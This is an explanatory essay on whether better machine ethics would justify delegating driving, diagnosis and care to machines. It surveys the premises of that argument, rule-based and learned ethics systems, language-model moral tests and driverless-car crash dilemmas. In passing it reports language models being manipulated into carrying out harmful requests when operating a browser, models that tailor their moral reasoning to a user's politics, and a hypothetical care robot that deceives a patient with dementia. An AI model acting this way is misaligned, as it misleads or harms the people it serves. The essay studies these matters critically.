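# Delegating driving, diagnosis and other high-stakes tasks to machines with better ethical decision-making

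## The argument that better machine ethics would allow more delegation

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines whose own behaviour is ethically acceptable. It took shape as a field around 2005, alongside a much larger literature on how people should design and use machines. Some of its founders argued that machines that made better ethical decisions could take over tasks that people now think too risky to delegate. Driving is the standard example, and several others come from medicine. These tasks are high-stakes because a wrong decision can kill, injure or seriously wrong someone.

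### Delegation and decision support

Delegation means letting a machine make and carry out a decision without a person approving each case. With decision support, the machine advises and a person decides.

Driving shows that there are intermediate stages between decision support and delegation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automated driving from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 the car may warn the driver that it is drifting out of its lane, but the driver does all the driving, so this is decision support. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver watches the road throughout. At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, and a person must take over when it signals. At level 4 the car does all the driving within set limits, such as certain streets or weather, and brings itself to a safe stop without help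 if something goes wrong. Level 5 has no such limits. A level 4 car may still have someone in the driver's seat, but it can also operate driverless, with nobody at the wheel or steering remotely. Delegation is therefore complete by level 4. Level 2 is harder to classify, because the driver approves nothing in advance and can only overrule the car, if there is time.

In diagnosis, the same program can be used to support a doctor's decision or to replace it. Suppose software reads a scan and estimates the probability of cancer. If a radiologist gets the estimate and decides what to do, the hospital is using the software as decision support, but if the software's output books a biopsy or sends the patient home without a doctor looking at the case, the hospital has delegated the decision.

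### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The philosopher James Moor supplied much of the field's vocabulary. He used "implicit ethical agent" for a machine that is designed to behave acceptably but doesn't represent any ethical principle, and "explicit ethical agent" for one that represents ethical principles and uses them to decide what to do. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, an essay for Philosophy Now, he described explicit agents as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics".

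The stock example of the implicit kind is a cash machine, which hands over the right sum every time although nothing in its program represents honesty. *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan's 2021 defence of the field, gives a deliberately crude example of the explicit kind. When their imagined car cannot avoid a crash, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers into the lane with fewer, to maximise total happiness. They thought engineers could probably build a simple version already, and treated whether anyone should as a separate question. Moor also described full ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentionality and free will, but the argument about delegation does not depend on them.

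### Where the argument comes from

Allen, Wallach and Smit wrote in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) that a capacity for moral decision-making would let artificial moral agents (machines that act as if they were moral agents) operate in settings that people might otherwise consider "too risky".

They started from the limits of product safety. Nobody blames a toaster that catches fire, though its designers may be at fault, and the same is true of a complex autonomous system that does harm without recognizing it. But that does little to protect the people the system might hurt. Hundreds of engineers, often at different companies, contribute to such a machine, and perhaps none of them can predict how the complete system will act in a new situation. They concluded that the machine itself must therefore recognize the harm its options might cause and choose among them accordingly.

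Allen and colleagues used the driverless train as an example. London Underground first tested one in April 1964. Engineers maintained that such trains were safer than human drivers, but rail workers feared for their jobs and passengers doubted the safety claims, so London kept drivers in charge of taking trains through the stations. Allen and colleagues expected a good safety record to reduce some of this resistance. They also felt sure that most passengers would still believe that some emergencies, including ones that raise ethical questions, need human judgement. This claim about passengers is a guess, and the history they tell is mostly about jobs and safety.

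In 2007, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, made the same argument about the future of the whole field of AI. They wrote that whether society allows autonomous machines may depend on whether researchers can build in safeguards against unethical behaviour. Their evidence that the public fears such machines came largely from plays and films, from *R.U.R.* to *The Matrix*. They gave another reason in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply to critics. Too few people are available for work such as looking after the elderly at home, and the Andersons think it ethically better to develop machines for that work than not to, provided the machines do it ethically.

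The Andersons wanted explicit agents for reasons that bear directly on trust. A machine with an explicit principle can cite it when someone demands a justification, which a machine that merely behaves correctly cannot do. People can inspect the principle and the agreed cases from which the machine learned it. Unlike a list of responses to particular situations, a principle also gives an answer in situations the designers did not foresee. In Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons say that a learned principle can "ideally" ensure ethical behaviour in such situations. The word "ideally" is needed because a principle drawn from clear cases may give the wrong answer in an unclear one.

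### The four premises

None of these authors set the argument out step by step. Set out that way, it needs four premises:

1. Driving, diagnosis and similar tasks cannot be done well without moral choices.
2. Machines' poor handling of those choices, or people's distrust of it, is what keeps the tasks from machines.
3. Engineers can improve the handling and can show that they have improved it.
4. Once they have, no other reason forbids delegation.

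If all four premises are true, better machine ethics would allow more delegation. If premise 1 is false, ordinary safety engineering is enough without machine ethics. If premise 2 is false, a machine with excellent ethics could still be unfit for use, for example because its sensors are not good enough.

Premise 4 is the most sweeping, and the founders allowed exceptions to it. Allen and colleagues wrote that if artificial moral agents turned out to have clear limits, people would have to intervene more in machines' decisions. The Andersons recommend keeping a person in the loop in some cases, such as when people disagree about the ethics.

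### The critique and the replies

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examined the reasons machine ethicists had given for building such agents and found none of them sufficient. They called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. They objected to moral reasoning by machines, but favoured putting autonomous machines into morally charged settings.

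Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's central point is that being in a morally charged situation differs from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a home for the elderly could hurt someone, and its trainers make sure that it is safe, but nobody demands that it reason about ethics. Corti is a program that analyses emergency calls for signs of a heart attack in the caller's speech and breathing, and reports the risk to the operator. A life may depend on the call, but the operator makes the decision, so Corti has no moral role. They add that the usual remedy for a machine that could do harm is a safety feature, such as the sensor that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger, or a limit on where people may use the machine. All this counts against premise 1, because it shows that a machine can work among life-and-death decisions without having to make any moral choice itself.

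Several replies focus on Corti. In Poulsen and colleagues, the philosopher Fabio Fossa pointed out that Corti is a decision-support system, so it cannot be used to show what delegation requires. He argues that if a person would have to exercise moral agency to do a whole task, a machine that does the whole task takes on the moral part too, and its designers can either deal with that part or ignore it. He thinks driving is such a task, and that a car that froze whenever a moral question came up would lose much of its appeal. He would rather engineers tried to build morally sensitive cars than have the technology banned or cars built with no moral sensitivity.

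Formosa and Ryan accept that a toaster needs nothing beyond safe design. They then describe three kinds of case in which safe design is not enough:

- A machine may allow harm by doing nothing, as when someone falls into a river beside it.
- It may have to weigh one person's safety against another's. A car faces this in an unavoidable crash, and so does a robotic triage nurse with too little medicine to go round.
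- Safety may conflict with another value, as when a patient refuses a drug, a problem for which the Andersons built a small program.

They argue that in such cases the machine may need its own moral capacities if passing the choice to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Emergency braking is their clearest example, because there is no time to involve a person.

The other way to keep machines from facing moral choices is to restrict their setting. This works for AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because its unpredictable moves affect only the game. Robbins later suggested that driverless cars would similarly need zones with special signs and markings, closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Formosa and Ryan answer that this would leave people outside the zones exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that even inside a zone one car can break down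 in front of another.

These replies make a fair case that somebody has to make the moral choices in driving, but a weaker one that the machine must reason its way to them. Defenders of machine ethics disagree on that second point. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, thinks implicit agents are enough wherever the domain is narrow. Even for crash dilemmas, he would have designers build the car to comply with the law and reason only about the facts. Adam Poulsen, the reply's lead author, wants explicit ethics in care robots that adapt to a patient's values but not in surgical robots, where an ethical decision in mid-operation could disrupt the robot's core goals and injure the patient. If he is right, engineers should keep ethical reasoning out of some of the riskiest tasks, which is in tension with the promise of 2006.

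Premise 2 is a causal claim with little evidence to support it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom or what the public is supposed to trust. Trusting the algorithm requires seeing how it works, trusting the designers requires a code of conduct, and trusting the development process requires standards and certification. None of these requirements is a capacity for moral reasoning. They also find it inconsistent to argue both that machines are too unpredictable for engineers to program every response in advance and that the public should trust them. The philosopher Erica Neely replied that people trust one another based on what others do most of the time, without full transparency or perfect consistency, and that machines should aim for the same.

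Alan Winfield, a roboticist who studies ethical robots experimentally, shared the critics' doubts. In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, he wrote that without field trials, nobody knows whether ethical machines would win more trust. An elderly person might come to trust a care robot that could explain itself and then behaved as she expected, but he doubted that the robot's ethics would contribute much to that trust. Formosa and Ryan concede that explicit ethics could even lower trust by making a machine harder to predict. For example, a weapon with ethical constraints might not explode if it detected a child nearby, and a care robot might deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine.

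Rosas raises a different difficulty for premise 2, perhaps without meaning to. He says that before Corti could send an ambulance itself, it would have to become reliable on a factual question, whether the caller is in danger of a heart attack. It could then dispatch ambulances without any ethical reasoning. If the rest of diagnosis is like this, the obstacle to delegation is inaccuracy, which better ethics would not fix. A defender of premise 2 could respond that someone still has to decide how reliable is reliable enough, which is partly a moral decision.

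Van Wynsberghe and Robbins challenge premise 3 by asking what standard anyone could use to call a machine's moral decisions better. Suppose a car drives off a cliff, killing its one passenger, to save five people in another car. People disagree about whether that was right, and no rule settles the matter the way checkmate settles a game of chess. They argue that anyone who claims machines are morally superior assumes that objective moral truths exist and that people can know them.

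Formosa and Ryan deny that the argument assumes this. They argue that a driver with a split second to choose acts on instinct, while a computer could have time to take moral considerations into account. Since it is better to do so before a life-and-death decision, the machine could act better than the driver whether or not there are moral truths. This is a decent argument that the machine's procedure could be better, but it doesn't settle whether its choices would be, because someone still has to pick the considerations and their weights. Formosa and Ryan point to broad agreement on the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics, but they acknowledge that the main ethical theories disagree about crash dilemmas. Any improvement would also have to be demonstrated, and Winfield noted in 2019 that explicit ethical agents existed only as a handful of laboratory prototypes. He thought any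 that reached real use would need tougher standards of verification than other robots.

The last objection grants the first three premises but disputes premise 4. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see a reason not to delegate even if machines became better moral reasoners than people. Aristotle thought that practising moral judgement was part of a good life, and people who delegate it may lose the skill. Formosa and Ryan take this worry seriously but think it would be perverse to keep making worse choices just for practice, when people would still get plenty of practice from relationships and decisions about how to live. They regard responsibility gaps, harms for which no one seems properly to blame, as a practical problem that regulation or convention can solve.

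However, they do not defend premise 4 for every task. They would leave some choices to people, such as how to vote, and they allow that people may want to stay in the loop when a weapon is about to kill. They think delegation is justified for other tasks, but they say a systematic account of which tasks to delegate still needs to be developed.

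## How machines make ethical decisions, and what would count as improvement

The argument for delegation assumes that engineers can improve how machines make moral choices and can show that they have done so. Both depend on the method the machine uses to choose. Researchers have built some machines that add up consequences, others that learn a principle from cases experts have judged, and others that obey written rules while they run. More recently, they have put moral questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. All four methods require people to make moral judgements, but at different stages, and those judgements are easier to inspect in some methods than in others.

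### Adding up consequences

According to act utilitarianism, the right act is whichever produces the most good on balance for everyone it affects, counting each person equally. The Andersons turned the classical version of the theory, in which the good is pleasure, into an algorithm. For each action open to it, the machine needs a list of the people affected and three numbers for each person: the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from 2 to −2, say), how long it will last, and the probability that it will occur. It then computes

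Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

where Σ means adding up over everyone affected, and it takes the action with the highest total.

A hypothetical hospital robot has one dose of painkiller and two patients. Ann is in severe pain (−2) that will last one day, and Ben is in moderate pain (−1) that will last three. The robot scores pain by multiplying its intensity, its duration in days and its probability. If Ann gets the dose, Ben's pain scores −1 × 3 × 1 = −3. If Ben gets it, Ann's pain scores −2 × 1 × 1 = −2. The robot therefore treats Ben, although his pain is milder. But if the drug has only a 60% chance of working on Ben, treating him leaves a 40% chance that he stays in pain, which adds −1 × 3 × 0.4 = −1.2 and brings the total to −3.2. In that case, the robot treats Ann.

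A medical estimate changed the robot's choice here without changing its ethics. But the choice also depends on a moral judgement, made by whoever set the scale, that a day of severe pain is exactly twice as bad as a day of moderate pain. Engineers face the same problem when they use a similar sum to weigh risks in traffic.

The Andersons thought a machine might follow this theory better than people do, because people tend to estimate instead of doing the arithmetic, favour themselves and those close to them, and overlook some of their options. The Andersons still rejected the theory as a complete guide, for two familiar reasons. It can justify sacrificing one person's rights for a greater total, and it doesn't account for what people deserve for their past actions.

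### Learning a principle from expert judgements

The Andersons preferred an approach from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each of which they should follow unless a stronger duty overrides it. For example, a person should keep a promise, but perhaps not if keeping it would do great harm. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a conflict, which gives a programmer no rule to implement. The Andersons therefore wrote a program to learn how to settle conflicts from cases on which ethicists agree.

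They tried it on a dilemma that doctors often face, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment the doctor recommends. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing or allowing harm) and beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare). Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a strong violation to +2 for strong fulfilment, with 0 if the duty is not involved.

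Anderson and Anderson's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands the consequences. The drug would probably prevent complications, but they are unlikely to be severe.

| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Nonmaleficence | −1 | +1 | −2 |
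| Beneficence | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Adding the scores in each column gives 0 for accepting the patient's decision and +1 for trying again, so a machine that only did this would press him to reconsider. But according to Anderson and Anderson, medical ethicists would accept his decision, so the program has to find another way to combine the duties.

Their scale allows 18 different profiles of this dilemma. The Andersons gave the program the right answer to four of them, along with four wrong answers made by swapping the two actions. The program used inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule to fit a set of examples. It started from the most general rule possible, that any action is preferable to any other, which covers the wrong answers as well as the right ones. It then added conditions, each setting a minimum difference between the two actions' scores on some duty, until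 the rule covered all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

The principle it learned is that a health worker should challenge a refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. This principle gave the right answer for the other 14 profiles.

In the antibiotic case, the refusal is fully autonomous, so the doctor accepts it. If the patient refused out of an irrational fear, his decision would be less than fully autonomous, and the doctor should try again because the complications would do him some harm. If refusing only meant missing a modest benefit and did him no harm, the doctor should accept the refusal despite the patient's fear.

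The Andersons put the principle into two prototypes. MedEthEx, the medical adviser, is a decision-support tool that asks a health worker questions about the case, converts the answers into scores, and returns a recommendation with its justification. EthEl, an elder-care program, decides when to remind a patient to take her medicine and when to tell an overseer that she has refused it. A doctor enters the time the medicine is due, the most harm that could come from missing it, the most good that could come from taking it, and how many hours it would take for the harm to develop or the benefit to be lost. EthEl adjusts the scores as the hours pass and acts when the principle favours acting. EthEl is a small example of delegation because no person approves each reminder or call.

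The 14 correct answers are weaker evidence than they sound. The Andersons took the right answers from one published discussion of such cases, by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that other bioethicists would agree. All 18 profiles also involve one type of dilemma with two possible actions. More importantly, a person does the scoring. Telling a settled conviction from a passing fear may be the hardest part of a real case, and the program receives that judgement as an input. The Andersons acknowledged that gathering such information was a separate and considerable challenge.

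They have sometimes gone further than recommending a person in the loop, writing that machines should probably not act at all where ethicists disagree, even if that means people cannot use them as they would like. Taken strictly, that would rule out letting a machine choose what to do in an unavoidable crash.

### Enforcing written rules

In a third approach, people do the moral reasoning and write the rules before the machine starts operating. SLEEC rules, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express, have the form "when this happens, do that, unless …". Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed a way of writing them in 2022.

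*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. A group that includes ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users starts from a principle such as autonomy, then chooses something the robot can detect to stand in for it, in this case whether the user assents to a call for help. One resulting rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during that time.

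Software that checks rules for logical faults found two problems with this rule. The first is that it can conflict with another rule, which requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, the robot must call by the third minute but must not call before the fourth. The second problem is that an unconscious person cannot assent, so under the rule as written, the robot would leave her on the floor without calling anyone.

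Calinescu and colleagues repaired the rule by applying the ban only if the person is responsive and does not assent, and by shortening it from four minutes to one. The robot therefore had to be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognize whether it gets a response. The repair removes the contradiction, but it also protects a refusal for less time, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have preserved more of the user's autonomy. The software could detect the conflict, but deciding which value should give way was a moral choice for people.

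Engineers can also check a design against the rules before they build it. In one candidate design, the robot finished its current task before it responded to an emergency. The checking tool produced a sequence of events in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot called for help after the four-minute limit.

A rule can have several exceptions, and then their order matters. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot that guides diabetic patients through exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. One says that if the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. There are three exceptions:

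1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages her.
2. If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen how she is and what she would like to do.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

When more than one exception applies, the last one takes priority. Suppose a patient stops early, has already had encouragement and now has knee pain. All three exceptions apply, so the robot alerts the nurse. If the patient is tired but not in pain, the third exception does not apply, and the robot asks what she wants.

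A separate program, the enforcer, monitors the robot as it works and changes its behaviour when the robot would otherwise break a rule. De Sanctis and colleagues tested the enforcer in simulation and on a real robot, and report that it kept the robot within the rules with negligible delay. People can also change the rules without rebuilding the rest of the robot.

However, the enforcer can apply a rule only if the robot can tell whether its conditions are true. Under another SLEEC rule, a care robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless she is undressed, but should open them anyway if she is highly distressed. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) note that "undressed" and "highly distressed" are matters of degree. They propose giving each garment a score and comparing the total with a threshold that the user sets. If she gives a T-shirt 0.4 and trousers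 0.5, and sets the threshold at 0.8, she counts as dressed when wearing both. In another example, one sock and a hat score 0.23, so the robot keeps the curtains closed. The numbers make the rule usable, but choosing them involves a moral judgement about privacy, even though they look like technical settings.

### Asking a language model

A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Its developers then train it further to give answers that people find helpful and acceptable. When someone describes a situation and asks what to do, the model generates a verdict, with reasons if the person wants them. It can do this for any situation someone can describe, whereas the medical adviser handles only one kind of dilemma. But nobody can read the principle behind the verdict directly from the model, and the reasons it gives may have played no part in producing the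 verdict.

The Andersons distrust systems based on deep learning. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson said that these systems arise "in a black-box fashion from non-vetted data". He found it hard to see how anyone could guarantee that they would behave ethically, and he doubted that people would accept them without a guarantee.

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, an early attempt to build a language model for moral judgement. They trained it on people's verdicts about everyday situations so that it could judge new ones. Delphi is now mainly of historical interest, because general-purpose models answer the same questions and discuss them at length, but researchers still argue over whether predicting people's verdicts amounts to good moral judgement. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues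 (2025) compare it to predicting how people will answer mathematics questions. A system that did this perfectly would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so perfect prediction would not make it good at mathematics. They also cite 2022 experiments by Joshua Albrecht and colleagues, in which language models scored above human level on ethics datasets but made basic moral errors that people rarely make. Rewording a question without changing its moral content could reverse the models' verdicts.

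### Agreement with experts and with the public

Researchers have used different standards to judge whether these machines are improving. The Andersons measured their medical adviser's agreement with experts, while Delphi's developers aimed for agreement with the public. Both standards have merit. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki suggested in 2005 that household robots would be safer "imitating millions, not a few", because most people behave ethically without ever studying ethics. Susan Anderson took the opposite view in the 2021 interview, saying that people are far from ideal and that machines should not copy their values wholesale.

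In 2000 Colin Allen and two colleagues proposed a test that avoids defining ethical behaviour. A judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of what a person did in a dilemma and one of what a machine did in it, and picks the less moral action in each pair. The machine passes if the judge does not pick its actions significantly more often than the person's. The Andersons objected that ordinary human conduct is too low a standard, and wanted to compare the machine with a trained ethicist.

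Kilov and colleagues ran something close to both versions with six language models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. In the first experiment, the models and a group of ordinary people answered the same questions about 12 moral scenarios from published research. For each, they had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and identify what else they would need to know. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five tasks. The questions called the writers of both answers "participants", even when one was a machine.

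No model did significantly worse than the people on any task, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five. Its largest lead, in identifying relevant features, was still small. Its score there implies that judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. The comparison somewhat favored the humans, because Kilov and colleagues chose the best of the four to six human answers to each scenario.

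### Noticing what matters

Published scenarios show the reader what is at stake by leaving out irrelevant details and using loaded words such as "steal" and "lie". They may also have appeared in the models' training data. Kilov and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 12 new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided moral language. They also added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people judged the results.

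This time three of the six models did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying what was morally relevant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, which implies that judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing the features. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama did about as well as people on both tasks. No model differed significantly from ordinary people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, so the models' difficulty was mostly in identifying what was relevant.

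This finding is important for delegation because nobody highlights the morally relevant facts for a machine that is working alone. But it is not conclusive. Besides differing in the amount of irrelevant detail, the two experiments used different stories and drew most of their judges from different countries. GPT-4o had also rewritten the new scenarios, which may have made them easier for GPT-4o.

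The philosophers did not do significantly better than the ordinary people on any task either. Training in moral philosophy may not help with everyday dilemmas, or it may help but judges without the training cannot recognize the better reasoning. If the second explanation is right, the experiment measured how persuasive the public found the answers, and it cannot show whether a machine reasons as well as an expert.

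*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. The paper tested whether eight models could still pick out the morally relevant features of a situation after its description was altered with irrelevant material. The alterations significantly changed how many features the models listed, but had little effect on the moral content of the lists. The method is easy to repeat on a large scale because it needs neither human answers for comparison nor another language model as judge. But it measures stability, and a model that overlooked the same important fact every time would also be stable, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

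### Consistency, and getting better and worse at once

Another test is whether a machine favours the same outcome when the wording changes. One known failure is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could affect medical advice. A model might recommend letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled, but recommend against scheduling it if it is not, even when the patient's condition and the risks are the same.

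Lee and colleagues' test presents each dilemma in two versions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and left it badly injured and suffering. The first version asks whether to have a friend who knows how to kill it humanely do so. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Someone who thinks the deer should die would answer yes and then no, while someone who thinks it should live would answer no and then yes. A model that answers no both times lets the deer live in one version and die in the other, which the researchers count as omission bias. They count answering yes both times as action bias.

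The researchers started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection and used a language model to write the two versions of each. They had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a care ethicist, and kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least one role consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. The table gives the percentage of dilemmas in which each of eight models responded in each way.

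| Model | No both times (omission bias) | Yes both times (action bias) | Same outcome favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

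The number after each of the first six names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In all three families, the larger model showed less omission bias. Lee and colleagues caution that this pattern may not hold in general, since larger models may also differ in how their developers trained them.

Ranking models by a single measure can be misleading. Gemini 2.0 Flash would rank first on omission bias alone, but it had by far the most action bias, and it favoured the same outcome in both versions less often than Llama 3.1 70B did.

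Changing a model's instructions can reduce one bias while increasing another. Lee and colleagues tested four changes. Telling a model to state the relevant moral principle in one sentence before applying it, or to reason step by step, reduced omission bias on average and made its answers more consistent. But both changes also increased action bias, so in some cases where a model had wrongly failed to act, it may now have wrongly intervened. Telling a model to argue against its first answer or to imagine the reversed situation made omission bias worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that starts by favouring inaction then uses its reasoning to justify it.

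The dilemmas are deliberately hard, so these percentages do not estimate how often models would show the bias in ordinary use. Average omission bias was about 30% on the chosen dilemmas, but about 17% on a random sample of all the usable ones. Most of the eight models were small or dated when the paper appeared in October 2026, but five other models also showed more omission bias on the chosen dilemmas than on random ones.

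Saying no twice may not always be a mistake, either. Someone who believes, as many people do, that doing harm is worse than allowing it might refuse to order the deer's death and also refuse to stop a friend who has decided to kill it, without contradicting herself. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure does not show whether acting or not acting is morally better. Saying no twice is harder to defend in the surgical example, because a doctor's recommendation should depend on the patient's condition, and the schedule is not evidence of that.

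Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models show stronger omission bias than people do. The study used only 13 pairs of dilemmas, so the comparison needs repeating on a larger set. If the result holds up, it is evidence against the idea that machines are free of human biases simply because they are machines.

### Sound reasons

A machine could pass all these tests and still give acceptable answers for bad reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is only giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is reaching acceptable moral decisions reliably and for relevant reasons, including in new cases. The distinction comes from Haas and colleagues, who warned in 2026 of a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

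A machine that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons is likely to fail when the situation changes. There is some evidence that language models get right answers this way. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on these models, cites an experiment in which a model adjusted its moral justifications to suit whatever political identity the prompt suggested. The review also reports that scores on one standard test of moral reasoning fall substantially when researchers change the language or wording of the questions. It interprets this as a sign that the models match the form of good answers without reasoning from principles.

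Haas and colleagues identified two further obstacles, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations, so a test that varies one of them may reveal little about the rest. A model can also produce answers from several incompatible moral outlooks, so it is unclear whose competence a test is measuring. Some philosophers would deny that a machine without concern for others can be morally competent at all. Delegation raises the narrower question of whether the machine responds to the right facts and continues to do so.

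The older methods have an advantage here because people can inspect the medical adviser's principle and the care robot's rules. But both machines fail in situations their designers did not represent. For example, the first version of the rule would have left the unconscious user on the floor.

### Better outcomes, and conduct in real tasks

The remaining measure of improvement is how a machine's decisions affect people. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a survey of the debate by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, takes Formosa and Ryan's defence of moral machines to imply this standard. On this view, since people also disagree about ethics, the case for using a machine should depend on the consequences of its decisions, whether or not anyone can prove them correct. This would let researchers compare a machine with the people it might replace, but someone still has to decide which consequences count.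 A medical adviser that challenged every refusal of treatment might prevent more complications than one that followed the Andersons' principle, but it would also put pressure on patients who had made up their minds. Whether its outcomes were better depends on how much importance is given to patients' autonomy.

Few researchers have collected evidence of this kind. Reiter and colleagues note that researchers have generally tested prototypes only in controlled environments, without the unexpected dilemmas of real life. The tests of care robots come closest to a real task. They show that a robot obeys its rules, but not that patients do better when it does.

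None of the language-model experiments described here compared a model's score with its later conduct in a real task, so none shows that a good score predicts good conduct. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* warns that moral test results do not necessarily imply stable moral beliefs or suitability for ethical decision-making. Kilov and colleagues likewise cite research suggesting a gap between how well models discuss moral concepts and how consistently they apply them. In one study they cite, from 2024, Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful requests were easy to manipulate into carrying them out when operating a web browser.

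To close the gap, researchers would have to give a machine a moral test, use it under supervision, and check whether its scores predicted how it behaved and how people fared. Until someone does that for a given task, a higher score is weak grounds for removing the person who approves each decision.

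## Whom a driverless car should protect when a crash is unavoidable

In an unavoidable crash, the vehicle will probably harm someone whatever it does. In 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar described such a case, now known as the tunnel problem. A driverless car is carrying one passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child runs into the road, trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can go straight on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger.

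Millar asked what the car should do, but he was mainly concerned with who should decide. Someone could think the car ought to spare the child and still think a manufacturer has no right to kill its customer without asking. Millar treated the choice as an end-of-life decision for the passenger and argued that engineers lack the moral authority to make it for her, so they should find ways to build her preferences into the car.

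When the Open Roboethics Initiative, a research group, put the problem to its readers, 64% said the car should go straight on. Asked who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the designer or manufacturer. A reader poll is poor evidence of public opinion. Whatever the public thinks, Millar's comparison with end-of-life decisions has a weakness, because a patient who refuses treatment risks only her own life, whereas a passenger who tells the car to protect her is also deciding that the child should die. The comparison supports letting the passenger accept her own death, but it doesn't support letting her choose the child's.

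### Approving of one car and wanting to buy another

If passengers did choose, many might choose a car they considered less moral. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of about 1,900 people in the United States. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated how makers should program the car, from 0 (always put the passenger first) to 100 (cause the fewest casualties), and the median answer was 85.

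Approval depended heavily on the number of people at risk. It averaged 23% when sacrificing the passenger would save only one pedestrian. The tunnel problem also involves one passenger and one pedestrian, so the readers who wanted the car to go straight on were not unusual.

In the third survey, people rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car when they and a family member would be the ones sacrificed. The median was 19 for the car that minimized casualties and 50 for one that protected its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming the car. A car that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

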